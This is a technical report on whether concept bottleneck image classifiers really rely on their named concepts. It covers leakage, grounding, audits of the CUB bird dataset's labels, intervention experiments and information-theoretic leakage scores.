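# Testing whether concept bottleneck models rely on their named concepts

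## What a concept bottleneck model promises and how the promise can fail

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that classifies images in two steps. It first scores the image on a list of concepts that people named in advance, such as "blue crown" or "hooked bill", and then computes the class from those scores. Given a photograph of a Blue Jay, a CBM for birds outputs a high score for "blue crown", a low score for "yellow crown" and about a hundred other scores, which it uses to predict the species. An ordinary image classifier has no intermediate concept scores that a birdwatcher could check.

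*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and current form, although researchers had built similar models for faces and animals by 2009. The 2020 paper tested the design on two tasks. The first was grading knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The second was identifying bird species in the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 of its 312 annotated attributes as concepts.

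Unlike an ordinary classifier, a CBM lets a person read a decision by looking at which concepts scored highly and how much each one counts towards the chosen class. A person can also correct the decision. If "blue crown" scores low on a bird whose crown is blue, the user can overwrite the score, and the model recomputes the class. Replacing a predicted score is called an intervention. It changes a number inside the model and implies nothing about causes in the world. Koh and colleagues note that swelling may not cause arthritis, but entering the true value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade because the two are correlated.

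Both uses assume that the number labelled "blue crown" depends on the crown, and that the predicted class depends on the displayed numbers. The design encourages both but doesn't guarantee either.

### Two parts and three ways to train them

A CBM computes y = f(g(x)). The concept detector g turns the image x into one score per concept, and the label predictor f turns the scores into a class y. In the original bird model, g is a large pretrained image network and f is a single linear layer. Each species has one weight per concept, and the model picks the species with the highest weighted sum of concept scores.

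Training needs images that carry both a class label and concept labels, and it can proceed in three ways. Independent training fits the detector to the concept labels and, separately, fits the label predictor to the true concept labels, so the two parts meet only at test time. Sequential training fits the detector in the same way and then fits the label predictor to the detector's own outputs, errors included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising, over all training images i and concepts j,

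Σᵢ [ L_class(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

where each L measures the gap between a prediction and its label. The concept weight λ sets how much a wrong concept costs relative to a wrong class. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary classifier; as λ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for X-rays and λ = 0.01 for birds. With 112 concept losses in the sum, the bird setting still gives the concepts a combined weight of 1.12 against 1 for the class, but any single concept counts for very little.

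On the usual measures, joint training looked best for birds. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential one. An ordinary classifier misclassified 17.5%. The joint model also had the lowest concept error of the three bottleneck models, at 3.1% compared with 3.4% for the other two.

The concepts passed to the label predictor can also be soft or hard. Soft concepts are continuous scores, either probabilities or the unbounded numbers (logits) from which a network computes probabilities. Hard concepts are yes-or-no values. Concept labels can be image-level, recording what an annotator saw in each picture, as in the X-ray data, or class-level, giving every image of a class the same concepts. Because CUB's individual annotations are noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so every Blue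 Jay in the training set is labeled "blue crown", even if its crown is out of view.

Later designs changed the concept layer. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced each concept's single score with a vector. For "blue crown", a concept embedding model (CEM) computes one vector for the concept's presence, another for its absence, and a probability p. It shows the user only p, and passes the label predictor the mixture p × (presence vector) + (1 − p) × (absence vector). To intervene, a user sets p to 1 to select the presence vector or to 0 to select the absence vector.

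*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) removed the need for concept labels on the training images. A post-hoc CBM freezes a trained network and finds a direction in its internal representation for each concept, using either a separate set of example images or the text side of a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text together. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class from the image's position along those directions. A hybrid version adds a second predictor that works directly from the frozen representation, bypassing the concepts. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, adding this predictor raised accuracy from 52% to 68%, close to the original network's 70%.

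### Two links that can break separately

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a CBM can fall short of its promise, one concerning the link from image to concept score and the other the link from concept scores to class.

A concept score is grounded when it depends on the visible feature that its name describes. Suppose that the bird model's "blue crown" score ignores crowns and rises with the barred blue wings and black necklace of a Blue Jay. Those markings are a spurious cue, meaning that they accompany the concept in the training photographs but are not the concept itself. The markings and the crown also occur together in ordinary test photographs, so concept accuracy and species accuracy both stay high. Class-level labels make this shortcut especially easy, because a detector that recognises the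 species by any means can match every concept label assigned to it. Koh and colleagues warned in a footnote that a model with spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. Exposing the fault requires an image in which the markings and the blue crown do not occur together. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, and the CBM they tested still predicted the standard set of Blue Jay concepts, including "blue crown".

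The link from concepts to class can break even when the crown score does respond to the crown. Leakage is information about the class that reaches the label predictor through the concept layer but is not part of the concepts' meaning. Suppose Blue Jays and Indigo Buntings both carry the label "blue crown", and a jointly trained detector gives jays a score of 0.97 and buntings 0.91. A user who reads either score concludes, correctly, that the crown is blue. The label predictor can use the gap of 0.06 to tell the two species apart, although the gap has nothing to do with crowns. The joint loss barely penalizes this. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the lower score adds 0.064 to a bunting image's concept loss, or about 0.0006 after weighting by λ = 0.01. Moving from an even guess between the two species to 90% confidence in the right one lowers the label loss by 0.59.

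*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes the problem to the training objective. Each component of the concept layer must predict its concept, but no term in the loss stops it from also encoding other information. In the extreme case, a component could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained X-ray models with a single concept each and compared them with a predictor given that concept's true value. For the tenth concept on their list, the predictor had a root mean square error of 0.80 on the severity grade, and the independently trained CBM had 0.79. The jointly trained CBM had 0.44, even though the only input to its last step was its own estimate of the same concept. An estimate of a concept should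 not predict the grade so much better than the true value does unless the estimate also contains other information.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define this surplus using mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks when I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y), where ĉ is the learned score, c is the true concept label and y is the class. They distinguish this from leakage between concepts, in which, for example, the crown score carries surplus information about the wing. CEMs can carry more surplus information because a vector can hold far more than the single probability displayed.

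Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts prevent leakage. Rounding to yes or no removes the difference between 0.97 and 0.91, and Parisini and colleagues hold that independently trained models with binary concepts cannot leak, by definition. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) had already cautioned that leakage may remain an issue whatever form the concepts take. Saralajew and colleagues point out that under CUB's class-level labels, each species has its own pattern of 112 answers, so even a hard concept vector can identify the species. These positions can be reconciled because such a vector contains no information beyond the class-level labels, but may contain a good deal that is not visible in the photograph.

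Either link can hold while the other fails. A CEM might display a crown probability that follows the crown closely but still predict the species from other information in its vectors. A hard, independently trained CBM might predict the species only from its displayed answers, but base each answer on the wrong part of the bird. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) therefore scored grounding and leakage separately in five kinds of CBM with labelled concepts. They found that high concept and class accuracy can coincide with weak grounding and with leakage.

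### What a broken link does to reading and correction

An ungrounded "blue crown" score misleads readers about where the evidence lay. Leakage can mislead them less obviously. Parisini and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the model's concepts covers. If the model learns to encode signs of spread in the tumour grade score, a clinician cannot tell from the grade what drove the recommendation. Correcting the grade also alters the hidden information about spread, so the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to grade.

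Poor grounding also undermines correction, as Saralajew and colleagues argue. A label predictor fitted to the detector's scores learns weights that reflect what those scores actually track. If the "blue crown" score tracks the species as a whole, the predictor treats it as evidence of the species. When a user inspects the crown and enters the true value, that value describes only the crown, but the predictor still applies the weight it learned for the original score.

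Koh and colleagues found that correcting a model's concepts sometimes failed to help or made its predictions slightly worse. On X-rays, supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, but in a joint model with λ lowered to 0.01, replacing predicted concepts with true ones slightly increased the error. On birds, correction helped the independent and sequential models but not the joint one, which had the lowest concept error of the three. This may be partly because the joint bird model passes on logits. A logit has no natural "true" value, so the experimenters replaced each one with the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values. A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to correction, but its class error was 22.4% instead of 19.9%. Koh and colleagues concluded that class and concept accuracy alone are not enough to determine how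 well intervention will work.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes the assumption that leakage is harmful in itself. The paper argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and that a model confined to an incomplete list loses accuracy. It considers leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts miss and stays separate from the part of the representation that an intervention changes. In one experiment on birds with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 unlabelled units beside its concept scores reached 73.3% class accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained CBM. The two models detected concepts about equally well (a mean area under the ROC curve of 93.7% against 93.9%), and the leaky model also did better across the range of corrections. The leaky model needed an extra training term that penalises class errors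 remaining after every concept is set to its true value. Without that term, the same kind of model barely responded to intervention.

This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin correction. It is weaker evidence that users can understand the model's decisions by reading its concept scores. The two models differ by about 26 points of accuracy, and the 22 displayed scores do not show a user which decisions depend on the extra units. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a leak-free model with the same 22 concepts explains no more and is right less often. That seems fair as long as the user treats the scores as a partial account. The experiment also does not establish grounding, meaning that each score is based on the feature it names, since a crown score can rank photographs well even if the model computes it from the wings. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be necessary when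 concepts are incomplete, but they want the source of the extra accuracy identified before anyone credits it to the concepts.

### What "faithful" means

Much of this literature aims for faithfulness but uses the word for several different properties. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) define it generally as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. For CBMs, they take this to require correct concept detection and no leakage. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) call a concept layer faithful when it minimises the expected error against the true concepts on images from the task at hand. They distinguish this from leakage and note that the failures they study persist without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also speak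 of faithful representations when measuring how well a CEM's vectors align with the concept labels. Bader and colleagues call predictions faithful when they are based on what is visible in the image.

The same model can be faithful in one of these senses and not in another. A crown score computed from wing markings agrees with the true concepts as long as the task contains only ordinary Blue Jays, so it can count as faithful under Schmalwasser and colleagues' definition, but it fails Bader and colleagues' standard. A score that follows the crown but encodes the species in its second decimal place can satisfy both and still fail Moreau and colleagues' standard.

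From here on, concept accuracy means agreement with the concept labels, grounding means dependence on the named visible feature, and leakage has the meaning defined above. This report uses "faithful" only when describing a named work that uses the word, and explains what it means there. All of these properties come in degrees. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that a yes-or-no notion of faithfulness sets a potentially unrealistic bar for systems that process language, and called for a graded one. Grounding can also be partial, since a crown score may depend mostly on the crown and a little on the wing.

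## Why high accuracy on the standard bird dataset proves little

Papers that use CUB, the standard benchmark for CBMs, usually report how often the model picks the right species and how often its concept scores match the concept labels. Largely because of those labels, a model can do well on both measures even if its concept scores don't depend on the features they name.

### The photographs and their annotations

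In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe how they gathered the 11,788 photographs from Flickr, about 60 for most species. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, filtered and annotated them. The attribute vocabulary came from an online tool for identifying birds. It has 28 groups, which divide into 312 yes-or-no attributes. The belly colour group, for example, has 15.

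The workers also marked the position of 15 body parts in each photograph, or recorded that a part was out of sight. Five workers located each part, and the dataset gives the median position. But only one worker, with no birding expertise, supplied each attribute label. Koh and colleagues note that one worker may call a belly red where another calls it rufous, a reddish brown.

Workers also rated their certainty on a four-step scale from "not visible" to "definitely". Each rating covers a whole attribute group, as Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*. A worker who chose "probably" for bill shape may have been sure that the bill was not rounded but unable to decide between "dagger" and "pointed", and the rating would not show which attributes the worker was unsure about. They asked 89 people to describe two CUB photographs each, giving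 a probability for every attribute they found plausible. On average, the participants overstated high probabilities and understated low ones.

Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise in two steps that most later work has copied. They took the majority vote within each species, then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. They acknowledged that the vote misdescribes some individual birds, because parts can be out of view and plumage varies with sex and age.

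A separate problem with species accuracy is that a network's pretraining may have included some of the test photographs. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some CUB photographs also appear in ImageNet, the collection on which researchers pretrain many image networks, including the one Koh and colleagues used for birds.

### How the species can supply the concepts

After the vote, the concept labels form a table T with 200 rows, one per species, and 112 columns. The label of any photograph is the row for its species, c = T(y). A detector can use this without examining a single attribute:

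1. It recognises the species by any means available, such as the overall look of the bird. Call its guess h(x).
2. It outputs the matching row of the table, g(x) = T(h(x)).
3. When the guess is right, all 112 concept scores match their labels, so perfect species recognition gives 100% concept accuracy.
4. When the guess is wrong, the detector loses points only on the concepts that differ between the two species.

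When a lookup picks the wrong species, only the concepts that differ between that species and the true one are wrong. If the classifier misidentifies a share e of the photographs, and the two species differ in d of the 112 concepts on average, the concept error is e × d/112. The joint model of Koh and colleagues had a species error of 19.9%. If we assume d is 15, a lookup built on an equally accurate classifier would have a concept error of 2.7%, lower than the joint model's actual 3.1%. The joint model's concept accuracy is therefore no evidence against its using a lookup, though this comparison doesn't show that it uses one.

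A neural network can behave this way without storing an explicit table, because every concept score can draw on the features that best identify the species. Training on class-level labels favors this shortcut. A Blue Jay is labeled "blue crown" even when its crown is hidden, and a detector that looks only for a crown cannot fit that label.

The table can also be used to look up a species from its concept labels. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that replacing all predicted concepts with their class-level labels reduced species error on CUB to 0%. The same procedure left an error of about 29% on SkinCon, a dataset of skin disease photographs. Correcting every concept on CUB therefore amounts to telling the model the species.

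Another experiment in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* used only photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. The experimenters set concepts to zero when the relevant body part was out of view, a common practice that Koh and colleagues had adopted to keep their corrections realistic. Species error became more than seven times as high, because the label predictor had been relying on attributes that weren't visible in the photograph.

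The vote also penalises accurate descriptions of unusual birds. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. The model classified the birds with white underparts correctly by predicting that their underparts were black. Scores that matched their actual plumage could lead to the wrong species.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, separated the effect of class-level labels from that of labelling errors. They generated images of three playing cards, with the cards as concepts and the poker hand as the class. Every card labelled as present was visible. In one version, each type of hand always contained the same three cards, so the class determined the concepts. In two others, each type of hand could contain many different combinations of cards.

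Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in all three versions, but the attribution maps, which estimate how much each image region contributed to a score, differed sharply. When the combinations varied, about 70% to 80% of the positive contribution to most card scores came from the correct card. When the class fixed the cards, most scores did not concentrate on the correct card. The two, three and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so nothing in training distinguished them. One exception was the four of clubs, which appeared in two types of hand alongside different cards. Even perfectly accurate labels are therefore not enough to make a model rely on the named concepts if those concepts never vary independently.

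### How far the labels match the photographs

Saralajew and colleagues audited CUB by comparing the worker's original answer with the class-level label for each photograph and each of the 112 concepts. The two agreed on about 82% of these image-concept pairs. When the researchers kept only the answers that workers marked "definitely", they discarded about 45% of the pairs, but agreement rose to just 84%.

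In about 65% of the disagreements, or roughly 12 of every 100 pairs, the worker reported an attribute that the species label marks as absent. In the rest, about 6 of every 100 pairs, the species label marks an attribute as present but the worker did not report it, often because the part was out of view. Some disagreements come from workers' mistakes, such as describing a tail or body in a photograph that shows only a head.

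A detector that follows the visible evidence could match class-level labels on more than the roughly 82% of pairs that Saralajew and colleagues estimate, because it could also match the label wherever a worker was wrong. Their conclusion that a much higher score must come from recognising the species is therefore too strict. But for such a detector to reach the 95% concept accuracy of the CBM and CEM in the audit, about 70% of all the disagreements between workers' answers and class-level labels would have to be workers' mistakes. CUB has no second set of attribute answers to settle how many were.

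The audit also scored models on the labels they had not trained on. A CEM trained on class-level labels matched 94.9% of those labels in the test set but only 81.2% of the workers' answers. Saralajew and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sets of labels are broadly consistent. But perfectly looking up the class-level labels for each bird's species would match 82% of the workers' answers, so a detector that only recognised species would produce nearly the same result.

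The same figures imply that where the two labels differ, the CEM matched the worker in only an estimated 12% of cases and the class-level label in the other 88%. Let a be the share of all pairs on which the labels agree and the CEM is wrong, and b the share on which the labels differ and the CEM matches the worker. Then a + b = 5.1%, the CEM's error on class-level labels, and 82% − a + b = 81.2%, its accuracy on the workers' answers. So b is about 2.2% of all pairs, which is about 12% of the 18% on which the labels differ.

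### How much the annotated concepts reveal about the species

If a CBM uses only the information its concepts express, its species accuracy should be close to the accuracy those concepts allow. Saralajew and colleagues estimated that accuracy by training classifiers to name the species from the workers' 112 yes-or-no answers for each photograph, without the images. They did not use class-level answers, which would have let the classifiers look up the species.

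The best classifier, a small neural network with two layers of 256 units, reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Logistic regression and boosted decision trees did only slightly worse, so a more flexible classifier would probably not have done much better. Published CBMs commonly exceed 70% on the same task.

Saralajew and colleagues call 37.5% the centre of a reference band and warn against treating it as a ceiling. A worker's mistakes go straight into the classifier's input, whereas a detector trained on thousands of answers can average some of them out. Photographs also contain gradations that yes-or-no answers leave out. If two species both have blue crowns but one is consistently paler, a crown score that varies with the shade can help tell them apart. That score would depend on the crown, as a grounded score should, but a user who read it simply as "blue crown"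 would miss some of the information in it.

Espinosa Zarlenga stresses that concept lists are incomplete, which is another reason to expect legitimate accuracy above the band. A list is complete when the image adds no information about the class beyond what the concepts provide, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. If a feature helps identify a bird's class but no attribute names it, a model that uses that feature is responding to real evidence.

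CUB's concept list is complete almost by construction with class-level labels, since each row of the table identifies a species, but it is far from complete with the workers' answers. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some of the accuracy above 37.5% may come from visual evidence that the labels don't capture.

### Four ways for species information to enter a concept score

The audit identifies four design choices that can let species information into concept scores, and pairs each with a more restrictive alternative.

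The receptive field is the area of the image that can influence a given feature inside the network. In a ResNet, a common type of image network, it covers most or all of the image, so the head or the background can affect a wing score. A BagNet instead restricts each feature to a square patch of 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side. The largest patch covers about 2% of a 224-pixel image, the size used in the audit.

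Standard CBMs also compute all their concept scores from one shared set of features, which favours features that help with many concepts. The alternative is to give each concept its own features.

The way a network computes a concept's score also matters. The score is usually the product of a feature vector g(x) and the concept's weight vector w, which equals ‖w‖ × ‖g(x)‖ × cos θ. The angle θ measures how well the features align with the concept, but the score also rises with the length ‖g(x)‖, which is the same for every concept. In a standard CBM, the two lengths together accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. Fixing both at 1 barely changed concept accuracy, which fell from 82.8% to 81.6%, but cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, so the lengths had carried much of the information about species. The alternative, cosine scoring, uses only the angle.

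In joint training, the species loss also affects the concept detector. This effect, called task supervision, can make a concept score track whatever distinguishes the species. Training the detector on concept labels alone prevents this.

Saralajew and colleagues compared these choices by building a series of models from one template. Each model scores every concept at each position in the image and keeps each concept's highest score. After training, they froze the concept scores and fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the species from those scores alone. The probe's accuracy measures how much species information the scores contain. All the models in the table use cosine scoring and class-level labels.

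| Network | Features for each concept | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Separate | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |
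| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |

The receptive field made the largest difference. Restricting the network to 33-pixel patches lowered the probe's accuracy from 72% to 43%. Joint training then raised it to 55% while concept accuracy fell by about 20 points, as one would expect if the species loss makes the scores match their named concepts less closely. Sharing features lowered both probe and concept accuracy, probably because cosine scoring makes it hard for one feature vector to align with several different concepts.

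The whole 29-point drop should not be attributed to shortcuts, because small patches also hide legitimate evidence, such as a bird's wing shape or overall size, and concept accuracy fell as well. Swapping a ResNet for a BagNet may change more than the receptive field. Every model in the table also uses cosine scoring, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. Saralajew and colleagues therefore present the experiment as evidence of where species information enters, without claiming an exact breakdown.

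The paper also notes that the most restricted model, which uses 33-pixel patches, ends up near the reference band. It reached 43% with class-level labels but only 25% when trained on the workers' answers. The band has no stated width, so the match with 37.5% is loose.

### What the displayed scores leave out

The audit also examined a jointly trained CBM and a standard CEM, both using a ResNet18 that takes the whole image as input. A probe that predicts species from the displayed scores shows how much of each model's species accuracy those scores can account for. With class-level labels, the CEM's accuracy was 76.9% and the probe's was 69.7%. The gap was wider when the models were trained on the workers' answers, with the CEM at 67.5% and the probe at 52.2%.

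A linear probe on the CEM's internal concept vectors reached 75.0% and 68.6% accuracy in the two settings, close to the model's own accuracy. The information missing from the displayed scores was therefore present in the vectors. The CBM's gaps were smaller, at 3.6 points with class-level labels and 1.0 with the workers' answers. They are harder to interpret because the CBM's own label predictor, unlike the probe, was trained together with the detector.

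With class-level labels, rounding the scores to yes or no lowered the probes' accuracy by less than one point, as expected from the lookup argument, since the pattern of answers already identifies the species. With the workers' answers, rounding lowered the CEM probe's accuracy from 52.2% to 38.8%, close to the reference accuracy. The CBM probe's accuracy fell only from 57.2% to 52.1%, so even the CBM's rounded scores contained more species information than the human answers.

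Saralajew and colleagues also tried the lookup directly on the CEM trained with class-level labels. They rounded its scores and chose the species whose row in the table differed from them in the fewest places. This identified 70.5% of the species correctly without a trained label predictor. On average, the chosen row differed in only about 4 of the 112 concepts.

### Heads that stand in for wings

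Because a BagNet score comes from one known patch, Saralajew and colleagues could check whether the patch lay on the right part of the bird. They trained two versions of the most restricted model, one with class-level labels and one with the workers' answers. For each concept that was present, visible and correctly predicted, they checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay within about 34 pixels of the part named in the concept.

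| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels | Workers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model mostly used the head to score attributes of the body, wings and tail. A bird's head is very distinctive of its species, and under these labels anything that identifies the species predicts every attribute. The network and its patch size were the same in both runs, so the difference in labels caused the shift.

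Training on the workers' answers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In a stricter test, the researchers took pairs of concepts that share a description but name different parts, and checked whether the model's patch was nearer the correct part. The model scored 51.9% with class-level labels and 56.9% with the workers' answers, compared with 50% for chance. The low figures for tails and legs may be partly due to those parts being small, since the model's patches are spaced eight pixels apart on a grid.

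A CEM has no such patches to trace, so the audit blurred parts of the image to compare it with the BagNet model. Both models were trained on class-level labels. For each concept present, the researchers blurred the part it names and recorded how far the score fell. They then repeated the test on a random area and on an unrelated body part, since any blur might disturb a network.

In the BagNet model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the part named by a concept lowered that concept's score by 0.437 on average. The reported differences imply that blurring a random area lowered it by about 0.08 and blurring an unrelated body part by about 0.28, nearly two thirds as much as blurring the named part. When the named part was the head, the score fell by 0.755, compared with only 0.135 for other parts, which fits the reliance on heads.

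Blurring the named part lowered the CEM's scores, which are probabilities from 0 to 1, by just 0.034. That was only 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part did. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user who compared the scores before and after would have found little to explain the new prediction.

The two drops are not directly comparable, because the models use different scales, networks and image crops. A probability near 1 can stay almost constant while its logit falls considerably. This could make the CEM look less responsive than it is, but it would not explain why the named part mattered no more than an unrelated one.

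### A check on the labels of any dataset

An evaluator can look for the same weaknesses in another dataset before testing any model on it.

The quickest check is to group the images by class and count the distinct concept vectors in each group. If every group has exactly one, a model can reach 100% concept accuracy by predicting the class and looking up its concept vector. If groups have several but one dominates, this lookup will still do well. To measure how well, the evaluator can train an ordinary classifier, replace each predicted class with that class's most common concept vector, and score the result as if it came from a CBM. If a real CBM scores no higher, its accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything beyond the class.

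The README of *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (CUB) describes a file that helps with this check by giving the percentage of the time that people judged each attribute present in each species. Attributes with values near 0 or 100 hardly vary within a species, while the majority vote hides the most variation in those with values near 50.

The next measure is label agreement, the share of image-concept pairs on which class-level and image-level labels match. Reporting it separately for "present" and "absent" labels helps, because most concepts are absent from most images and these shared absences can make agreement look high. Where only class-level labels exist, people need to label a random sample of the images. Two annotators per image are much better than one. If they agree with each other on 97% of pairs but with the class-level labels on only 82%, the class-level labels don't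 match what the images show. If they agree with each other on only 83%, most of the mismatch could be annotator noise.

The pairs where the two kinds of label differ are also a useful test set for the model. A detector that responds to what the image shows should match the image-level label on most of them, especially where the two annotators agreed.

Measuring concept-only accuracy requires image-level concept labels for enough images to train on. The evaluator trains several types of classifier to predict the class from the concept vectors, using the same training and test images as the CBM, and takes the best accuracy as the reference. If the CBM is far more accurate than this reference, it is using other information, which may be finer visual evidence, an unlisted feature or a shortcut. Accuracy close to the reference does not establish grounding, because the CBM could still base its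 concept scores on the wrong parts of the image.

Removing images in which the relevant parts are hidden solves only some of these problems. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a study that showed people a model's concept predictions for two sparrow species. The researchers kept only CUB test photographs that clearly showed every relevant body region, so participants could verify the predictions by eye. They chose six concepts whose class-level labels differed between the two species. Each label therefore identifies the species by itself, and a detector could match all six by learning to tell the two species apart.

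## Testing whether the class prediction depends on the displayed concepts

Checks on a dataset's labels show how well a model could do without detecting its concepts. Once a model is trained, an evaluator can also test how its class prediction depends on its concept scores. These tests take little compute because they work on the concept layer alone. Some measure how much the scores reveal about the class, some exchange detectors between models, and others overwrite or delete scores and record any change in the class prediction.

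### How soft scores carry extra information

Joint training encourages leakage, but leakage also occurs when the detector never receives class labels. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a detector for two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, so the right answer to both was always no. They then froze the detector and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the detector's two probabilities. Half the digits were odd, so the true concept values allow no more than 50% accuracy, but the network reached 69%.

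This works because the probability depends on how far an image lies from the detector's boundary between "four" and "not four". Digits that look more like a four get higher scores. The "is a four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues left out a relevant concept. The class depended on three independent numbers and was positive when at least two of the numbers were positive, but the CBM had concepts only for the signs of the first two. Knowing those two signs gives an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.875, meaning an 87.5% chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. The jointly trained CBM reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number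 with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score with no information about that sign would have an AUC of 0.5. Adding a spare unlabelled unit didn't help, because the unit did not consistently encode the missing concept.

One remedy is to train the two parts separately and pass hard concepts from the first to the second, but this lowers accuracy. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a 2022 model that Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez designed to recover the lost accuracy. It keeps its concepts hard and predicts them one after another, so that each can depend on the earlier ones. A separate hard channel carries information that the named concepts miss. This puts the extra information in a known place, but Moreau and colleagues object that part of the prediction now bypasses the concepts.

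### Measuring leakage in bits

Parisini and colleagues turned their definition of leakage, I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y), into a score. It is the difference between the two sides divided by the entropy H(y), which is the uncertainty about the class, in bits, before anyone looks at the bird. Each side is itself a drop in entropy, so I(c; y) = H(y) − H(y | c). The division makes tasks with different numbers of classes comparable. Moreau and colleagues write the resulting concepts-task leakage score (CTL) as

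CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In a synthetic task from the Parisini paper, the class is positive when either of two concepts is present. Suppose, for example, that a bird belongs to the class if it has a blue crown or a hooked bill, and that each feature occurs independently in half of all birds. Three quarters of the birds then belong to the class, so H(y) = 0.811 bits. A bird with a blue crown always belongs, while any other bird belongs only if its bill is hooked, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. On average, 0.5 bits remain once the crown is known, so the true crown concept provides 0.311 bits of information about the class.

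Now suppose the detector gives every blue crown a score of 0.9, and every other crown 0.3 if the bill is hooked and 0.1 if it is not. Rounding these scores gives 100% concept accuracy, yet the unrounded score completely determines the class. The table also includes a weaker leak, in which the choice between 0.3 and 0.1 matches the bill only 80% of the time, and a detector that has no leak but makes random mistakes.

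| "Blue crown" score | Information about the class | CTL |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.311 bits | 0 |
| Also encodes the bill, always correctly | 0.811 bits | 0.62 |
| Also encodes the bill, correctly 80% of the time | 0.450 bits | 0.17 |
| No leak, one crown in ten misread at random | 0.172 bits | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness in CTL. That detector loses about 0.14 bits to random mistakes, so it could take in roughly as much outside information as the detector in the third row and still have a CTL of zero.

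The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same subtraction to pairs of concepts. In the version that Moreau and colleagues use,

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)))

In the example, true crowns and true bills share no information. The crown score that always encodes the bill correctly shares 0.5 bits with a clean bill score. The crown score has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the bill score has an entropy of 1 bit, which gives an ICL of 0.41. Real concept scores are continuous, so an evaluator has to estimate these quantities from samples, either by sorting scores into bins or by fitting smooth densities.

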